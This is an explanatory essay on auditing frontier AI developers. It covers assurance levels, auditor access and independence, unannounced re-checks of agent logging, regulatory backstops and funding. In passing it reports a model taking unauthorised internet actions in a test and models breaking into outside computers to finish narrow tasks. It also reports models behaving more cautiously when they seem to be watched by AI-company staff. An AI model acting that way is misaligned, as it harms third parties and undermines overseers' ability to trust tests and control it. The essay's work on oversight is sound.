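The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with developers. Both are government bodies, but neither can fine a company or order it to fix a fault.

Some outside reviews have led to quick fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and the company said it had responded with engineering fixes and other changes. Anthropic reported that a weakness found by government testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

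These examples show that a developer may act on a finding without any threat of a penalty. They are also the kind of finding a firm has most reason to correct. The problem was specific, OpenAI could fix some of it in a day, and a criminal who found it first could have harmed customers and embarrassed the company. Most of the evidence that the fixes worked comes from the companies.

A more expensive response followed in August 2026. The British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, a few days after Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This is hard to explain if firms make only free or profitable corrections. But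 Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' computers, so the company had lawsuits, customers and its reputation to consider as well as the institute's report.

Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It had already described both faults in earlier documents about its models, so finding and publishing the problems had not been enough to solve them. Fixing a model's behaviour is often much harder than patching a security hole, and a developer may fail even if it tries.

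### A small group of volunteers

Most of what we know about these reviews comes from two companies. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models. The developer cooperated with 12 of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Firms that invite an evaluator in may already take safety more seriously than others, or expect to do well, so we can learn little from their response about how a developer that would rather keep evaluators out would respond.

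There is also no comparison group. Anthropic changed its risk reports between February and August 2026, but its models improved rapidly over the same months and it had several security incidents. It might have made the same changes without METR. Comparing it with a similar developer that had no outside reviewer would help separate these causes, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the ones that refuse reviews also publish less about themselves.

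These companies were also under legal pressure. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August. METR has no enforcement powers, but developers have to consider that regulators may read its reports too.

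## What an audit regime for AI developers would need to achieve

Outside reviewers have found faults at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can rarely confirm that the companies fixed them permanently. An audit regime would have to find the faults a developer has missed or hidden, get them corrected, and later confirm that the corrections lasted. Most proposals cover finding faults in much more detail than correcting them and checking the corrections later.

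### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices. Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in more auditing because they work for METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which assess AI systems or sell related services.

Under this proposal, auditors examine the whole company, because a correct result about one model can mislead. A developer may control its public chatbot strictly but be careless with a more capable model that only its staff use. It may also connect a model to a new tool after the model has passed a test.

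The proposal grades audits by how hard the auditor looks, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spends weeks testing one system for dangerous capabilities; reads company documents; mostly trusts what the company reports | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
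| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's own tests, sampling logs and decision records, interviewing staff and checking that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Stays for years with full access to models and authority to examine anything; follows major decisions as they happen; accounts for computing power | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
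| AAL-4, very high | Adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-4 that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in length and access but covered only one subject.

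Auditing would not replace regulation or a company's own safety work. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for whistleblowers and clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

### A missing log

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to log everything its internal AI agents do, so that staff can spot an agent exceeding its permissions. The agents run 10,000 sessions a day, but 800 leave no log because a research team turned off logging to speed up its experiments.

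An AAL-1 auditor would probably read the logging policy and miss the gap. An AAL-2 auditor might find it by comparing a sample of sessions with the logs, if the sample included that team. An AAL-3 auditor could compare the logs with all the computing power the agents used, a check that would be much harder to get around.

### A standard to audit against

This finding is clear because the promise was specific. If the framework had promised only "appropriate monitoring", a developer could have argued that logging 92% of sessions was enough.

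Two studies support specific standards, but only indirectly, because neither compared a specific standard with a vague one. A review of audit reports found that auditors of large online platforms in the EU mostly checked paperwork where the legal duties were vague. In Norway's randomised trial, labour inspections changed little, and the researchers suggested that the lack of numerical limits on psychological strain might explain why. The EU review is more relevant to AI developers than most evidence from factories because it covers digital companies.

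Standards for AI are still vague. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk" in the federal framework it proposed in June, although the framework's provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

If a standard is specific, a company may focus on meeting it and neglect the risk it was meant to reduce. For example, a developer could log every session but record too little to show what the agent did. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals fixed and letting auditors change their tests as the technology changes.

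### Access to people as well as documents

The evidence for giving auditors deeper access is fairly persuasive, but it comes only from case histories, because nobody has compared similar audits with more and less access. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress rose when METR included unreleased models, and PwC passed Facebook's privacy controls during a period when Facebook learned of a serious misuse of data.

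Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none. In the logging example, a researcher could explain in five minutes what an auditor might never find in the files.

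The auditor may also become friends with that researcher. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, calls desks for auditors inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Supply-chain audit records give this worry some support, since auditors reported fewer violations when a team member had visited the factory before. Rotating embedded evaluators would help, but it would also remove people who know the company well.

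Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Under this rule, an auditor who was refused access to the research team's sessions would report that the logging claim had failed, instead of leaving the claim out of the report.

### An auditor the developer does not choose or pay

This requirement has the strongest evidence because the Gujarat trial tested it in a randomized experiment, although together with back-checks and accuracy bonuses. How well the result applies to AI audits depends on what the auditor measures. A second team could recount missing logs, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. But two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, and a back-check could not easily show which was wrong.

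The White House accord lets companies choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that because the accord does not define independence, two developers could both comply even if their audits differed greatly in quality. An auditor might even review controls it had helped to design. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who can provide it.

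Some people may distrust even auditors who are independent of the company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. If the critics are right, these evaluators could be biased towards exaggerating danger. Repeating a sample of each auditor's work would catch errors that overstate danger as well as those that understate it. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body, modelled on the American accounting board, that could do this and withdraw the accreditation of bad auditors.

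### Publication and deadlines

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson, who worked on the OSHA lottery study, provides good evidence that publicising one workplace's violations led other workplaces to comply better. OSHA issued press releases about firms whose fines exceeded a cutoff, so he could compare cases just above and just below it. He calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

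The result may not carry over well to AI developers. Those workplaces knew that OSHA could inspect and fine them next. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so few firms could learn from another's embarrassment.

Publishing an audit report achieves little if the developer can remove the important findings. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted report with a regulator and that an independent party settle disputes over redactions. In the logging example, an auditor could safely publish the share of sessions without logs immediately, but identify the affected systems only after the developer had fixed the logging.

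There is little evidence on whether deadlines help, and nobody has compared similar firms with and without them. Silicon Valley Bank left urgent findings open for more than a year, while most Bangladeshi factories in the Accord missed their deadlines but eventually made the repairs. For AI developers, it may make more sense to tie a deadline to an event than to a date. For example, the research team might have to restore logging before it gives its agents a more capable model.

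### An unannounced re-check

The best evidence for repeat inspections comes from studies that follow organisations over time. Chinese power plants cut pollution while inspectors were in the province, but pollution rose again within months. A developer can turn a logging setting back on for an auditor even more easily than a power plant can turn on a scrubber.

AI auditors have one advantage over most factory inspectors because computing records build up even when no auditor is present, whereas a missing machine guard leaves no trace once somebody puts it back. An auditor who arrives without warning could pick a random day from the previous month and compare the agents' computing use with the logs, as long as the developer could not alter either record.

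Brundage and colleagues list unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, alongside technology that does not yet exist at the necessary scale. An unannounced visit to recheck a single earlier finding needs none of that technology, so developers could agree to it now.

Surprise is harder to achieve when the auditor tests a model's behaviour. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, in which models responded differently depending on the identity researchers gave the user. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Chiodo would therefore sample a model's ordinary use. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, objects that such samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems.

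### A backstop

Case histories of banks, aircraft makers and nuclear plants suggest that firms take advice more seriously when somebody can impose severe consequences for ignoring it. Neither the workplace records nor the randomised trials isolate the effect of that threat, but the reasoning should apply to AI developers, since they too have to weigh making a correction against the consequences of not making it.

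Under OpenAI's June proposal, a federal agency would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block their release. Khan notes that a developer could also release a model if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly constrain developers. A few days later, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

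Disciplining bad auditors would not be enough, because a developer could still ignore a good audit. The regulator that backs up the audits also needs some independence from politics. Officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *AP sources* (2026). If a president's staff can influence a regulator's findings, a developer may find it easier to win over the White House than to fix a fault that an audit has found.

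### The same finding under three arrangements

Suppose logging the research team's 800 daily sessions would cost the developer $3 million a year, mostly by slowing experiments. The auditor reports that the sessions aren't being logged, and the developer turns logging on. Four months later, the team moves to a new tool that leaves 600 sessions a day unlogged.

If the auditor only gives advice, the new gap may go undiscovered, because the developer has marked the finding as closed and nobody returns to check. The developer might also have declined to spend the $3 million in the first place. Developers have quickly fixed some faults that government testers reported to them privately, but many of those repairs were probably cheaper.

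With a published report, customers and insurers learn that 8% of sessions had no log, and some of them ask what the developer is doing about it. That makes the first correction more likely. The auditor finds the new gap at the next yearly audit, eight months after it opened:

Sessions without logs = 600 × 30 days × 8 months = 144,000

In an audit with a backstop, the auditor also sends the full report to a regulator, which gives the developer 30 days to restore logging or stop running those agents. An unannounced re-check in the sixth month finds the new gap after two months:

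Sessions without logs = 600 × 30 days × 2 months = 36,000

The regulator then suspends the new tool until it keeps logs. A single $1 million fine would cost less than a year of logging, but a suspension stops the experiments the team was trying to speed up.

The re-check accounts for the whole difference between 144,000 and 36,000. An auditor without a regulator's backing could also return in the sixth month if the developer had agreed to it. The regulator's powers matter when the developer does not want to pay for the correction or let the auditor back in.

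### Is there anything to verify yet?

Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks talk of verification is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that the model was trained to do well on them.

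She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Developers could then copy one another's methods, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Readers could also judge the quality of an evaluator's work, which is difficult when the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

Other evaluators share her doubts about the science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the test setting.

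Cotra is right about broad claims such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low", and an audit that certified one today could give false comfort. But an auditor does not need a theory of misalignment to count missing logs or check whether a company ran the tests it described or patched a vulnerability. Auditors could start with these narrower claims while researchers work on the broad ones. Publication cannot fully replace confidential access, because some evidence would help attackers or competitors. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much a developer may want to withhold.

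### The case for staying voluntary

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours the White House accord because companies can adapt their controls quickly and choose an expert auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Rules written in advance can be too prescriptive and hold back innovation. If a company breaks its public promise, the Federal Trade Commission may be able to act.

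Cato also notes that a new developer that never signed the accord might face no consequences for ignoring it, and that nobody has defined the "robust" controls that signatories promised. It adds that the government's powers are just as unclear, which could let officials punish companies they dislike. This is a good argument for writing the backstop into law, with limits and a right of appeal.

Letting developers choose their own auditors is the weakest part of the case, and much harder to defend than letting them choose how to meet a standard. Plants in Gujarat could choose their auditors, who routinely reported pollution as lower than it was. AI companies may care more about their reputations, but Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown leading developers failing to police themselves.

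### Penalties and candour

If honest logs lead to fines, a developer may stop keeping them. Staff may also avoid writing down their worries or talking to auditors. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

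American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by separating reports from punishment. Pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Many people have used the scheme, which shows that they will report mistakes when they feel safe. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

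Penalties can also encourage companies to disclose violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American facilities that reported their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced enforcement, and if reporting protected them from prosecution. The study compared records, so other differences between the facilities may have contributed. But the results suggest that companies are most willing to report violations when they fear being caught and expect better treatment for reporting.

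An AI regime could likewise waive the penalty for a developer that reported its logging gap promptly and closed it on time, and impose it in full if the developer hid the gap or missed the deadline. The aviation scheme mainly protects individuals, whereas this waiver would protect the developer, so staff would need separate protection from their employer. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, since a developer might otherwise sue over an honest but damaging report.

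### Who would do the work, and who would pay

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI safety at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

That may be enough to begin. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks. Suppose that five developers each needed four reviews of that size every year:

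2.5 people × 11 weeks × 5 developers × 4 reviews = 550 person-weeks

At 46 working weeks a year, this is about 12 full-time people. That excludes re-checks and continuous monitoring, and the 12 would need rare skills. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, which would take far more people. Still, if auditors are scarce, it is better to start with a few important controls than to wait.

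At the AAL-2 estimate, one audit for each of five developers would cost around $5 million a year, which is little for companies of this size, although Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". It is harder to collect the money without giving the companies influence over the result. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but do not recommend one.

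*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Germany's TÜV system of safety inspection as a precedent. The system grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. A shared inspector has less reason to please any one member, and an inspector that also insures the boilers has to pay if it misses a crack and the boiler explodes. AI is much harder to insure, because a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay and there is little past experience on which to base a price.

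Khan raises the possibility of the government doing the audits itself, which might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and prefer private auditors under public oversight.

### Models that change between audits

If a developer replaces its main model every three months, a yearly audit of that model is out of date for nine months of the year. Desai points to a new commercial scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. This would help, but a developer can change a model's tools or safeguards overnight.

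Brundage and colleagues would have auditors conduct new reviews after releases and incidents, and review slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. Software would continuously check for changes in how the developer has set up its systems.

Auditors can also concentrate on controls that stay in place when models change. For example, a rule that every internal agent must leave a log applies to each new model. Software could compare sessions with logs every day.

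Somebody still has to act on the results, as China's monitored power plants showed when they relapsed. A daily count of missing logs would achieve little if only the developer's managers saw it, so the auditor should receive it too and tell the regulator if the number stays high.
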